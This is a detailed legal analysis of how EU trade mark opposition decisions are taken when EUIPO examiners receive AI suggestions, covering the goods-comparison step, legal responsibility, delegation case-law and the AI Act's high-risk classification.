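# Human responsibility for decisions suggested by AI in administrative adjudication: the case of EU trade mark oppositions

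## How an EU trade mark opposition is decided and what the AI supplies

In administrative adjudication, public officials decide individual legal disputes outside the courts, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit or whether a company may register a name to which a competitor objects. The official applies a legal test to the case, gives reasons and is responsible for the result. In a growing number of offices, artificial intelligence (AI) software now suggests an answer before the official decides, sometimes with reasons, but the decision is still legally the official's own. It is hard to say how much of the judging the official must still do, and how a party or a court could tell whether the official did it.

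Trade mark disputes in the European Union are a good place to study human responsibility for AI-suggested decisions, because the legal test has separate steps and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) in Alicante, which applies it, has been describing its AI tools in public since at least 2022. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/1001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), an EU trade mark has equal effect throughout the Union, and EUIPO can register it only for the Union as a whole. The office received a record 327,000 trade mark and design applications in 2025, according to *EUIPO will continue to be human-centric says EUIPO Executive Director* (2026), a report by CITMA, the British trade mark attorneys' institute, on a speech by EUIPO's head, João Negrão.

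### From filing to decision

An applicant files a sign with a list of the goods and services for which it wants protection. EUIPO checks on its own initiative whether the sign can work as a trade mark; a word that merely describes the product, for instance, cannot. It does not look for conflicts with other people's marks. EUIPO's *Guidelines for Examination of European Union Trade Marks* (2025) explain that owners of earlier rights have to watch for new applications themselves and, where necessary, file an opposition, which is a request that EUIPO refuse the application.

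The owner has three months from the publication of the application to file an opposition, and EUIPO cannot extend this period, according to the law firm Barker Brettell's *Opposition procedure at the EUIPO* (2025). EUIPO's Opposition Division, which decides oppositions at first instance, then checks that the opposition is admissible and notifies both sides. This starts a two-month "cooling-off" period for negotiation, which the parties can extend once, by 22 months. If they don't settle, the opponent has two more months to submit all its evidence, according to another law firm, Marks & Clerk. The applicant then replies and may demand proof that the opponent has actually used an older mark.

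Some cases take years. Under the Guidelines in force since 1 July 2026, parties who have jointly suspended a case for six months can have the suspension extended automatically by another 18 months (EUIPO, *Entry into force of the 2026 edition of the Guidelines for Examination*, 2026). The earlier right must stay valid up to the date of the decision, as the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in February 2026.

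When the exchange closes, an examiner takes up the file. "Examiner" means any EUIPO official who prepares or takes a first-instance decision, including a member of the Opposition Division. The Division can refuse the application for some or all of the contested goods and services, or reject the opposition. The losing side can appeal.

The examiner has some freedom to choose which earlier marks and legal grounds to examine. An opponent may rely on several of each, and EUIPO need not examine them all if one is enough to refuse the application. It normally starts with whichever looks "most effective", usually the closest sign with the broadest list of goods. The examiner has much less freedom over facts. EUIPO may rely only on what the parties have put forward and on facts that are well known or that anyone could learn from generally accessible sources. This restriction does not apply to legal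 concepts. If an applicant concedes that its goods are similar to the opponent's, the examiner must still decide the point, because the parties can agree on facts but not on how the law applies to them.

### The test for likelihood of confusion

Article 8 of the Regulation contains the grounds of opposition. An application to register a mark identical to an earlier one for identical goods fails automatically. An earlier mark with a reputation is protected even against use on quite different goods, if that use would exploit or harm the reputation without due cause. Most of what follows concerns Article 8(1)(b), under which EUIPO must refuse a mark if both the marks and the goods or services are identical or similar, and a likelihood of confusion results.

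The legislature never defined "likelihood of confusion", so the Court of Justice did. Its *Canon* judgment of 1998 defined it as the risk that the public would believe the goods or services under two marks come from the same or economically linked businesses. If the new mark merely reminds a shopper of the old one, the shopper is not confused in this sense. The likelihood-of-confusion chapters of EUIPO's *Guidelines for Examination of European Union Trade Marks* (2025) break the test into steps, and the examiner first compares the goods and services.

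Applicants sort their lists of goods and services under the Nice Classification, an international scheme of 45 classes, but a shared class is only weak evidence of similarity. EUIPO treats cars and bicycles as dissimilar although both are vehicles in Class 12, and it treats meat extracts as similar to spices although they are in different classes. The examiner instead applies a set of factors from the case-law. *Practical Guidance for Comparing Goods and Services* (Bieza and Gylling, 2023), written by two officials of EUIPO's Operations Department, sorts these factors by weight. The strong factors are the nature of the goods, their purpose, whether one is indispensable for using the other, whether they compete, and whether the same kind of business usually makes both. Method of use, distribution channels and the relevant public carry less weight. The examiner uses these factors to grade the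 goods as identical, similar to a high, average or low degree, or dissimilar.

The relevant public consists of the people who buy the goods that the examiner found identical or similar in that first step. The courts represent this public by an average consumer who is reasonably observant, pays more attention to some purchases than to others, and remembers the earlier mark only imperfectly when encountering the later one.

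The examiner then compares the signs as that consumer would see, hear and understand them. The overall impression matters more than the details, and similarity of sound alone can be enough to establish a likelihood of confusion. An opposition can also succeed because of confusion in only one language area, so the examiner may confine the analysis to speakers of that language. Parts of this comparison follow fixed rules. For example, since July 2026, two word marks that differ only in capitalisation count as identical.

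The Opposition Division then assesses how distinctive the earlier mark is, meaning how well it identifies goods as coming from one particular business. The more distinctive the mark, the broader its protection. An opponent can use evidence of market share, advertising or consumer recognition to try to show that use has made its mark more distinctive. The Court of Justice has declined to set a percentage of recognition at which a mark becomes highly distinctive.

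Finally, the examiner weighs all these factors together. A close resemblance between the signs can make up for a slight resemblance between the goods, and vice versa. No rule sets how much weight each factor gets, so two careful examiners could presumably grade every factor the same and still disagree about the result.

### When the comparison of goods ends the case

Even identical signs cannot compensate for a complete lack of similarity between the goods and services. EUIPO instructs its examiners to reject the opposition "without addressing the remaining sections of the decision" if all the goods and services are dissimilar.

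A recent case illustrates how hard this can be on an opponent. The Romanian Society of Endocrinology publishes a journal and owns an EU word mark that begins ACTA ENDOCRINOLOGICA (BUC) and covers publications, among other things. Another Bucharest entity applied to register a logo reading Acta Endocrinologica (Buc) for services that included delivering magazines and compiling medical reports. The society opposed the application, but the Opposition Division rejected the opposition for those services in August 2024. EUIPO's Board of Appeal upheld the rejection based only on a comparison of the goods and services. The Board reasoned that delivery companies do not make the magazines they carry and that medical reports are prepared by doctors.

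In June 2026 the General Court (2026), which hears challenges to the Boards' decisions, dismissed the society's action. It held that similarity of marks and similarity of goods or services are cumulative conditions, so the Board did not need to make an overall assessment once similarity of goods or services was missing. The society's point that the central elements of the two marks were identical was therefore never weighed. The General Court also rejected the argument that the applicant would in practice deliver only this one journal, because it compared the goods and services as described in the two lists, which referred to magazines and publications in general.

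The two possible mistakes about goods therefore have unequal effects. If an examiner wrongly finds the goods dissimilar, the inquiry under Article 8(1)(b) ends, and the decision contains no comparison of signs that might alert a reader to the mistake. An examiner who wrongly finds them similar goes on to compare the signs, and clear differences there may still lead to the correct result. Mistakes about the degree of similarity are harder to see. If the examiner finds a low degree where it should be high, every later step may look sound even though the overall assessment is wrong. The comparison of goods also fixes the relevant public, so the mistake can affect how the examiner assesses the signs.

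A mistaken finding that goods are dissimilar does not always decide the whole opposition. An opponent who also relies on a mark with a reputation can still pursue that ground even if the goods are dissimilar, and if the mistake concerns one item in a long list, the opponent may lose only on that item. Where the signs are so different that nobody would confuse them even on identical goods, EUIPO may assume that the goods are identical and reject the opposition because of the signs. Still, "dissimilar" is a strong candidate for the AI output that most needs checking in an opposition.

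### How the goods comparison tool works

Before it used AI for this step, EUIPO already had a reference work, the Similarity Tool, which is a searchable database of pairs of goods or services. For each pair it gives one of five results, from identity to dissimilarity, and where the goods are similar it also gives the criteria behind the grade. It is meant to ensure that two examiners comparing the same pair reach the same result, and EUIPO keeps updating it. Under the 2025 Guidelines, examiners must follow it, and Bieza and Gylling also called its pairs and outcomes binding. EUIPO's summary of the main changes in the 2026 edition lists no change on this point.

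No database contains every pair of goods or services that can come up in an opposition. Where a pair was missing, Bieza and Gylling told their audience to look for analogies by searching for broader or narrower terms and asking whether the results carry over. In their example, a list that included safety seats for children was compared with an earlier mark for vehicles and their parts and fittings. To decide whether a child's seat is a vehicle part, the examiner reads the whole list, considers the literal meaning, consults TMclass (a database that arranges terms in a hierarchy) and only then turns to the Similarity Tool, where an entry on safety belts might serve as a comparison.

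In February 2022, EUIPO presented a tool that automates much of this search, in slides entitled *New EUIPO AI tools, empowering customer services*. The slides use the example of comparing kefir with jam. If the Similarity Tool's database contains that exact pair, the examiner gets the known result. The software also runs a semantic search, which matches terms by meaning instead of spelling, over pairs from sources that include EUIPO's previous decisions. For kefir and jam, it might find yoghurt paired with preserved fruits, or milk products paired with cooked fruits. An algorithm then uses the historical data to predict the result of the new comparison, though the slides do not show a prediction for kefir and jam.

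These outputs differ considerably in legal standing, though they may appear side by side on a screen. An exact pair from the database binds the examiner, while a neighbouring pair is an analogy, and someone has to judge whether it holds. Yoghurt is close to kefir, but "milk products" also includes butter and cheese, so an old finding about milk products may rest on goods that have little in common with kefir. The prediction is further removed from the case, since it reflects what EUIPO has tended to decide about roughly similar goods.

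A prediction that accurately reflects EUIPO's past practice can still be wrong about a new case because of how the opposition procedure works. The office may have found goods dissimilar in an earlier case only because the opponent failed to prove a fact. EUIPO gives the example of wear-resistant cast iron and medical implants. The office will not investigate whether anyone makes implants from such iron, so an opponent who claims this must prove it. A later opponent might supply the evidence that the earlier one lacked. Markets also change, and the examiner must assess the likelihood of confusion as it stands on the date of the decision. Predictions can still be useful, particularly for everyday goods about which the parties submit no evidence.

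In the 2022 slides, an examiner is quoted as finding the prediction "more than 90% accurate". This is one person's testimonial about their own cases, given without the number of cases or a definition of "accurate". If the examiner saw the prediction before deciding, it may also have influenced some of the decisions that agreed with it. The same slides report early test results for a different tool, which looks for faulty images in design applications. These were much lower, at over 70% correct in one group of tests and over 50% in another.

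Two other testimonials are perhaps more informative about how examiners used the goods comparison. One examiner found the analogous results precise in most cases and otherwise still useful as "a general idea of the closeness" of the goods. Another reported being able to use more reasoning by analogy, so the tool was already contributing to that examiner's reasons as well as to the result.

### What EUIPO uses and what it plans

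*EUIPO Responsible Approach to AI* (Bhartiya, 2025), by an EUIPO official and dated 25 November 2025, gives the clearest public list of the AI services that EUIPO uses across the life of a trade mark. Two of them are for oppositions. One finds assessments in past decisions that are relevant to the examiner's comparison of goods and services. The other finds past decisions about pairs of signs with textual, phonetic and visual similarities to the pair in dispute. Both support the examiner in drafting the decision and present their results "to the examiner for review".

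Both descriptions are of retrieval, and neither includes the prediction that EUIPO showed in 2022. EUIPO may have dropped it, or it may still run inside the service and be left out of the short description; the public record does not show which. Another diagram in the same slides places tools for comparing goods and comparing signs among the stages of examination, but it lacks the heading "current use", so it is weak evidence that they are running. In *EUIPO announces its approach to AI*, an undated commentary on EUIPO's published account of its tools, the law firm Boult Wade Tennant likewise understands that the AI helps examiners with particular elements of a decision and that no tool generates whole decisions.

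In April 2025 EUIPO published an article outlining further plans for AI under its Strategic Plan 2030 (Nurton, 2025, in *Transformation of IP Offices through responsible use of AI*). AI was to support translation and the comparison of goods and signs. A new case management system would group cases, allocate them to examiners and flag potential issues early. AI could also help with "the early drafting of decisions" on relative grounds, which include likelihood of confusion, so that examiners could concentrate on verification and validation.

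That last phrase describes a different job from searching by hand, the method Bieza and Gylling taught in 2023. An examiner who searches by hand forms a view of the goods while looking for analogies, whereas one who validates a draft sees a finished view first. Nurton also wrote that examiners will keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, and Bhartiya repeated this seven months later. That assurance is about who answers for the decision and doesn't specify how much of the thinking the examiner has done.

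Later statements add little detail. According to CITMA, Negrão told the institute's conference in April 2026 that EUIPO ran several AI services and was developing more, and that a human would still make the final decision in any process. CITMA's account does not mention a drafting tool for oppositions, but such a tool is plausible. The European Patent Office, a separate organisation that grants patents, scheduled a "smart communication drafting tool" for its examiners in the EPO's *Annual Work Plan 2026*. In July 2026 the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) reported that Uruguay's trade mark office had introduced an assistant that drafts observations and administrative communications, which an examiner must validate. That tool deals with formal checks, which are much simpler than assessing likelihood of confusion. EUIPO also has internal rules on generative AI, the kind that writes text.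 According to the law firm Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, these rules cover factual accuracy, bias and invented content.

EUIPO opened a related tool, Early TM Screening, to the public in November 2025. It lets a business test a mark before applying for it. According to the launch notice (EUIPO, 2025), the tool uses AI to detect conflicts with earlier marks, check for descriptive words and find similar decisions on grounds that EUIPO examines on its own initiative. In the notice, EUIPO describes the results as purely informative and mentions expert simulations and pilot feedback before release, but gives no figures.

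A lawyer at the firm Katten tested the tool in its first days for the National Law Review's *Early TM Screening* (2025). The tool is supposed to compare goods and services term by term and classify each as identical, similar or dissimilar to those of an earlier mark. In the lawyer's tests, this comparison was "not reliable at this stage" and often could not be made. Only the check for descriptive words was labelled beta at launch, so that label does not excuse the problems with the comparison.

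This is one practitioner's year-old impression of the public tool, given without a count of searches. EUIPO has said that it wants to give users tools similar to those its examiners have, but that does not establish that both use the same comparison software. The kind of failure still matters, because a blank does little harm when the examiner can see that the comparison remains to be done, whereas a wrong "dissimilar" looks the same as a right one.

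### Four kinds of help

EUIPO's past and planned descriptions do not distinguish between several things that an AI system can do for an examiner. The table separates them, again using kefir and jam. For illustration, it assumes that the answer is "dissimilar" and that the opposition rests on these goods alone.

| Kind of help | What the examiner would receive | What EUIPO has said |
|---|---|---|
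| Retrieving precedents | Past decisions that compared yoghurt with preserved fruits | In use, November 2025 |
| Predicting one finding | "Kefir and jam are dissimilar" | Shown in February 2022; absent from the November 2025 description |
| Suggesting an outcome | "Reject the opposition" | Not among the services listed in November 2025 |
| Drafting the reasons | A paragraph on why consumers would not expect one producer to make both | Planned, April 2025 |

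One tool can give several kinds of help at once, as the 2022 tool did when it offered both neighbouring pairs and a prediction. Each kind leaves the examiner different work. An examiner given retrieved precedents still has to read them and decide whether they fit, although the selection can influence the answer, for example by ranking five decisions that found dissimilarity above one that found similarity. A predicted finding answers one step of the test, and the examiner can work through that step independently and compare. A suggested outcome combines all the steps, so an examiner who disagrees with it cannot see which step they disagree with. A draft shows the steps, but it also supplies the text that the parties and any court will later use to try to work out what the examiner thought.

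An AI suggestion is any output offered to the examiner as an answer to a question in the case, from a single similarity finding to a full draft. Supporting reasons are the explanation, precedents or draft text that accompany it. Retrieved precedents don't fit neatly into either category. Formally, they are material for the examiner's own answer, but each includes an outcome, and an examiner in a hurry may treat the top result as the answer.

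Deference means adopting a suggestion because the tool made it, without judging the question oneself. An examiner who compares kefir with jam, concludes that they are dissimilar and then finds that the tool predicted the same has not deferred, though the file may look the same as that of a colleague who simply clicked "accept". Following the Similarity Tool's pairs is not deference in this sense either, because they are instructions that EUIPO has adopted and can be asked to defend. EUIPO has not adopted predictions drawn from neighbouring pairs in this way, so an examiner who treats one as binding because it appears next to binding pairs has deferred without noticing.

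## Who must take the decision and who answers for it

An examiner who accepts an AI prediction without thinking about it is still named on the resulting decision. EU trade mark law specifies whose names a decision must carry, but it is fairly vague about what those people must have done beforehand.

### Three members, named on the decision

Under Article 161 of the Regulation (European Union, 2025; consolidated text of 1 December 2025), three members of the Opposition Division take each decision, and at least one must be legally qualified. The Regulation uses "examiner" only for officials who deal with the application itself and calls those who decide oppositions "members", though both do examining work.

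Under Article 27 of the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2018/626, a single member may decide only the listed questions of costs and procedure. That member can settle who pays which costs, pause a case, join or separate several oppositions, reject an opposition as inadmissible early on, or close a case that no longer needs a decision on its merits. None of these decisions involves comparing goods or signs. Three members must decide any case whose outcome depends on likelihood of confusion, even if the comparison of goods alone settles it.

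The Regulation does not specify how the three members divide the work. If one member drafts the decision with the help of an AI tool and the other two read only the draft, the decision may depend on one person's reading of the file, or on nobody's if that person deferred to the tool. The parties would be much better protected if each member read the file separately, though all three might still make the same mistake if they saw the same prediction first.

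Several provisions make sense only if the members are human. Under Article 169, a member with a personal interest in the case may not take part, a party may object to a member it suspects of partiality, and two of the three members must not have taken part in examining the application. The article does not stop EUIPO from using the same software for both examination and opposition. A party who thinks that a tool tends to return "dissimilar" cannot object to the tool under Article 169 and has to challenge the decision instead. Article 159 lets the Executive Director appoint "any other unit or person" to take decisions, but that would be a weak basis for letting software decide oppositions, because Article 161 assigns them specifically to Divisions with a legally qualified member.

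Under Article 94(2), every decision must indicate the department and the names of the officials responsible. Those officials must sign the decision, or it must carry EUIPO's seal, though the Executive Director may allow other means of identification when decisions are sent electronically. Article 94 does not require any mention of software, so the parties learn who answers for the decision but not which findings began as AI suggestions or whether the named officials checked them.

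### Four senses of responsibility

When an office promises that its examiners remain responsible, it may mean that they have the authority to decide, must give the parties reasons, must pay for damage or take the blame. The law does not assign all four of these responsibilities to the same person. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts that two products are dissimilar. One member of the Opposition Division adopts the prediction without considering it, the other two agree, and the opponent loses.

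The wrong prediction does not affect authority. The Division took the decision, which stands unless the opponent appeals, normally within two months.

The duty to state reasons is the obligation to explain a decision well enough for the parties to challenge it and a court to review it. Article 94(1) places this duty on EUIPO as an institution, but the members of the Division have to perform it. They must give reasons about the goods, such as different producers or different purposes, because "the tool predicted dissimilarity" only describes the software's output. Those reasons become the members' own, whether or not they thought of them. Article 94(1) also protects the right to be heard, which is a party's right to comment on the reasons and evidence behind a decision against it.

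EUIPO is mainly responsible for compensating damage. Article 145(3) requires it to make good any damage that "its departments or [...] its servants" cause in the performance of their duties. Since the article covers departments, the opponent need not prove which individual made the mistake. But in *Bergaderm* (2000), the Court of Justice required a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to confer rights on individuals, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. Where an authority has real discretion, the breach must be manifest and grave. An arguable misjudgement about two products will seldom meet this standard, but adopting a prediction that nobody examined might, if the opponent could prove it.

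An opponent who wins an appeal can recover some costs, but not from EUIPO. Under Article 109, the losing party bears the other side's fees and, up to fixed limits, its other essential costs. The trade mark applicant would therefore bear these costs even if a mistake in EUIPO's software had made the appeal necessary.

The examiner is much better protected from having to pay. Article 144 extends the EU's Protocol on Privileges and Immunities to EUIPO's staff, and the Protocol shields officials from lawsuits over their official acts. Article 145(5) leaves claims by EUIPO itself to the EU's staff rules, and Article 22 of the Staff Regulations allows the Union to recover its losses from an official only in cases of serious misconduct. If an outside company supplied the tool, EUIPO might have a claim under the contract. EUIPO could well use an outside supplier, since its slides in NIPO's *techno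 future and IP* (2025), hosted by Ukraine's intellectual property office, list buying AI alongside reusing and building it.

Discipline has a lower threshold than compensation. Under Article 86 of the Staff Regulations, an official who fails to comply with their obligations, even through negligence, is liable to disciplinary action. EUIPO could thus, in principle, discipline an examiner for a mistake that gives the opponent no right to compensation. Whether accepting a wrong prediction is negligent would depend on what EUIPO had told its examiners to check and how much time it had given them. Because the decision carries the examiner's name, people can also blame the examiner informally, even if the mistake was not negligent.

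### What makes a decision the official's own

Officials have always relied on other people's work, such as clerks' summaries of files and specialists' opinions, but the decision still belongs to the official who takes it. Public law developed limits on this reliance decades before AI.

One limit is the rule against unlawful delegation, which bars an official from handing a power to someone else without legal authority. The leading EU case is *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme for equalising the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own and responsibility would actually shift to the delegate.

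Acting under dictation is subtler, because the official formally keeps the power to decide but lets someone else's view settle the matter. In the English case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of always refusing unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister, though free to take advice and even give it great weight, had in effect let a colleague decide. Where EUIPO's own procedural rules do not cover an issue, Article 107 directs it to principles generally recognised in the member states. An English judgment can therefore illustrate the point but does not bind EUIPO.

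Neither doctrine fits an AI tool neatly. Both assume that another person or body took over the choice, whereas EUIPO controls its own software and Article 94 treats every decision as a decision of the Office. Article 161 weakens the argument that an office cannot delegate to its own equipment, because it gives oppositions to the Opposition Division and not to EUIPO at large. EUIPO may instruct its Divisions on how to apply the law, and the binding pairs in the Similarity Tool are such an instruction. A prediction computed for one file is different, because nobody at EUIPO considers that pair unless the Division does.

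Under Article 166(7), members of the Boards of Appeal are not bound by any instructions in their decisions, so EUIPO could not order them to follow a prediction. They may still face the same temptation to defer to one, because EUIPO's *Boards of Appeal Action Plan 2026–2030* makes the responsible adoption of AI in decision-making a major focus.

The Court of Justice came closer to addressing habitual reliance in *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The European Commission refused after a group of experts advised that a European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission told the Court that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. The Court accepted that the Commission could rely on experts, but declared the refusal invalid. One reason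 was that nothing showed these experts had the technical knowledge the question required, so the Court found that the Commission had not examined the case carefully and impartially.

By analogy, always agreeing with a tool would not in itself make an examiner's decisions unlawful. The tool's fitness for the question would matter more. An examiner who did not know how often the tool's predictions were wrong, or for which kinds of goods, would find it hard to defend relying on it.

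In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered how much thinking a decision requires. A tax official entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Mr Pintarich paid, but the tax office then claimed further interest and maintained that it had never decided to waive it.

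Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated systems were making it outdated to assume that a human mind is behind each decision, and that the legal concept of a decision had to change as well. He also objected to letting an authority disown a letter that its recipient reasonably took for a decision.

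The majority's rule would do little to stop examiners from deferring to AI. An examiner who reads "dissimilar" and clicks "accept" has reached a conclusion of a sort, so even a thoughtless acceptance would probably count as a decision. The rule can also hurt people it might seem to protect, as it did Mr Pintarich, who had relied on the letter. EU law avoids this result. Since *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice has decided whether a measure can be challenged by asking whether it has binding legal effects. An opposition decision that no member had thought about would still exist, and the losing party could appeal against it. The members' lack of thought would be relevant to whether the decision was lawful.

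Australia's trade mark law does not require a decision to involve a mental process. Under section 222A of the Trade Marks Act 1995, the Registrar of Trade Marks may arrange for a computer program, under the Registrar's control, to make decisions under the Act. The law treats such a decision as the Registrar's own, and the Registrar may substitute another if satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect. This does not mean that the Australian office uses programs to decide contested oppositions.

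An advantage of the Australian rule is that nobody has to pretend an official considered the case, and the head of the office answers for the program. But a party loses the assurance that a person looked at its arguments. The EU Regulation has no equivalent clause, so EUIPO would probably need new legislation before a program could decide an opposition by itself. EUIPO also has less room to correct a mistake on its own initiative. Article 103 lets it revoke a decision only within a year and only for an obvious error attributable to EUIPO, which would rarely include a debatable finding about similarity.

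### A named human with little control

EU law thus requires a human decision-maker, but this requirement may make that person convenient to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when such a system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

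An examiner with a file on kefir and jam is in a better position than a pilot with seconds to react. Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes situations closer to the examiner's office work. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a human does little more than rubber-stamp the machine's output. His examples include border searches based on airline passenger data and content moderation on social media. To judge whether a human's involvement is meaningful, he considers factors such as the time available for each task, the person's qualifications and their authority to change the result.

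For EUIPO, the scapegoat objection concerns blame much more than money. An examiner will hardly ever have to compensate anyone, but could face discipline or a poor appraisal over a tool that other people chose and configured. Opposition examiners have the qualifications and authority that Wagner asks for, but it is doubtful whether they have enough time.

The Staff Committee of the European Patent Office (EPO) raises a related objection in *AI and Quality*, its slides for a 2025 staff meeting. It argues that a human final decision is not enough, because without systematic human review of the intermediate steps, AI influences the result and "humans lose the control". Staff adopted a resolution on the EPO's AI policy with 638 votes in favour, 32 against and 23 abstentions, according to Techrights (2025), a website critical of the EPO's management.

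The committee's main example is classification, the sorting of patent documents into technical categories so that later searches can find them. Since June 2024, in fields where the EPO considers its AI proficient, software has compared the AI's suggestions with categories assigned by other patent offices or by staff without authority to classify in that field. If the two match under certain conditions, the file closes automatically, without review by a classifier authorised in that field. The EPO aims for 90% of classification tasks to need no human intellectual work, up from 46% when the committee presented its slides.

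The committee also polled the staff who manage classification fields. Of 247 respondents, 167 were dissatisfied with the quality of the automatic procedure, 33 were satisfied and 47 did not know that it existed. The committee opposes the policy and ran the poll itself, and the poll measured satisfaction rather than error rates. The 47 are perhaps more telling, since staff cannot correct a procedure they do not know exists. According to the committee, a vice-president of the EPO replied that staff still did the work manually where AI had not met the required quality standards.

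The committee gives a weaker example when it objects that the EPO already automates "decisions" on the loss of rights for unpaid fees. A notice of such a loss may not be a decision in the legal sense. Under Article 99 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation, for example, EUIPO can tell a party that it has lost a right by operation of the rules, and the party then has two months to ask for a decision. Checking whether a payment arrived also takes much less judgement than comparing goods.

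The argument about intermediate steps applies especially to oppositions, where a finding that the goods are dissimilar can end the case. A member who examines only the last step will see that the rejection follows correctly from the finding, but may miss an error in the finding itself. Human review of the steps that can decide the case makes more sense than human review of every step. Nobody checks every translation or database search by hand, and an office that tried would lose most of the benefit of the tools.

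The offices reply that their examiners do more than approve results. Under the policy the EPO (2025) adopted in February 2025, the human decision-taker is accountable for final decisions, and the EPO is accountable for them to third parties. Users should independently verify AI-generated information "wherever possible". The EPO accepts responsibility for harm from AI-assisted decisions, subject to its internal rules and the applicable law, and commits to taking appropriate steps to remedy it. It will not accept inaccurate AI output as an excuse for a decision. *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, published in epi Information, the journal of the European patent attorneys' institute, adds that a search division checks all search reports and written opinions before they leave the EPO.

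These commitments answer part of the objection. Checking search reports means checking an intermediate step, and the EPO's acceptance of responsibility makes it harder to leave an injured party with only an individual to blame. The staff committee also reads one passage uncharitably. It cites the policy's remark that AI may "even supplant decision-making processes" as a sign that the EPO does not distinguish between assisting with a decision and making it, but the remark comes from a chapter on risks.

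However, the policy has gaps. It requires automatic logs and effective human oversight for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk areas omits patent examination, while including recruitment, examinations and disciplinary investigations. The ban on using faulty AI output as an excuse also covers individuals acting for the EPO. The institution therefore cannot blame the software, but neither can an examiner who had no time to check the output. The policy does not change the staff rules on personal accountability.

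AI is doing more of the work that precedes decisions, while intellectual property offices continue to say that humans make the final ones. Digital Watch's *European Patent Office expands AI use in patent examination* reports that, besides drafting tools, the EPO is developing AI for legal queries and for preparing documents for oral hearings, and that humans still make the final decisions. Officials at other offices give the same assurance, according to Preiss (2025), in *IP offices relying more on AI*.

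As written, EUIPO's own rules go further on this point. Communication No 1/2026, issued on 8 June 2026, makes staff fully responsible for content they generate with AI tools and requires them to review it critically before using it. Kangxin reports that the communication also calls for human oversight "at all stages", which is close to what the EPO's staff committee wants. But it concerns generative AI, so it may not cover a tool that predicts similarity from past decisions.

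A hypothetical case shows how time pressure can undermine these assurances. An examiner has to compare 12 contested products with 10 products under the earlier mark, a total of 120 pairs. The Similarity Tool settles half of them and a prediction is available for each of the other 60. Checking a prediction properly takes three minutes, so checking all 60 would take three hours, but the examiner has only one hour if they are to meet their output target. They check 20 and accept the other 40 unread. The target is an assumption, and nothing here shows that EUIPO sets a similar one. CITMA reports that trade mark filings at EUIPO rose by 9% in 2025, but this is weak evidence about any individual examiner's workload. At the EPO, the staff committee maintains that speed remains a prominent criterion in performance assessment and gives staff a strong incentive to reuse AI results directly.

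In this example, a human takes the final decision and the names on it are correct. If EUIPO's rule on critical review covers the tool, the examiner has broken it. Under a rule like the EPO's, the examiner could at least argue that verifying all 60 predictions was not possible. Either way, the examiner who ran out of time is formally responsible. Systematic review of every intermediate step would not help, because it would take the same three hours.

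The examiner could use the hour better by first checking the predictions that can end the case. A contested product counts as dissimilar only if it is dissimilar to every product under the earlier mark, so a rejection on this ground depends on all of those comparisons. If 15 of the predictions were decisive in this way, checking them would take 45 minutes. With 40, it would take two hours, and the examiner would need a lower target or permission to miss it. Only a manager can grant either, and Article 94(2) does not require the decision to name the manager.

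## What EU AI and data protection law require of the human check

The Trade Mark Regulation specifies who decides an opposition, but not how carefully they must check an AI system's suggestion. Two other EU laws address that check more directly. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions and bodies, restricts decisions made without human involvement. The legislature wrote both laws mainly to protect individuals, so they are rather poorly suited to a dispute between two companies.

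### Whether an opposition tool is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, migration and the administration of justice. Trade mark examination is not on the list. The only entry that might cover it is point 8(a), which the Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* calls the gateway for dispute resolution. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to help a "judicial authority", or someone acting on its behalf, with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". It also covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", for example in arbitration.

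Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this entry. The entry covers alternative dispute resolution only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and it excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. The recital also states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain these categories. In May the Commission published a draft for consultation, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy in *EU AI Act High-Risk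 Classification 2026*.

On the Commission's reading, the Opposition Division is probably not a judicial authority. The Commission excludes "quasi-adjudicative bodies", which decide cases without being equivalent to courts, and gives data protection and competition authorities as examples. It also refers to the Court of Justice's test for a court or tribunal, whose factors include permanence, compulsory jurisdiction, a procedure between parties and independence. The Division fits most of these factors well but is weak on independence, because EUIPO can instruct it on how to apply the law. The EU's General Court held in *Procter & Gamble v OHIM* (2002) that even the Boards of Appeal, whose members take no such instructions, are not tribunals.

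The case for high-risk status is stronger if it rests on alternative dispute resolution, which the Commission describes as adjudicating a dispute out of court with the assistance of an impartial body. Its examples include complaints boards and some professional regulators. An opposition has two parties with opposed interests, an impartial decision-maker and a binding result. The Commission wants parties to have the same protection whether binding adjudication happens in or outside the ordinary courts. An opponent who loses because of a mistaken finding of dissimilarity arguably needs that protection as much as a party to an arbitration.

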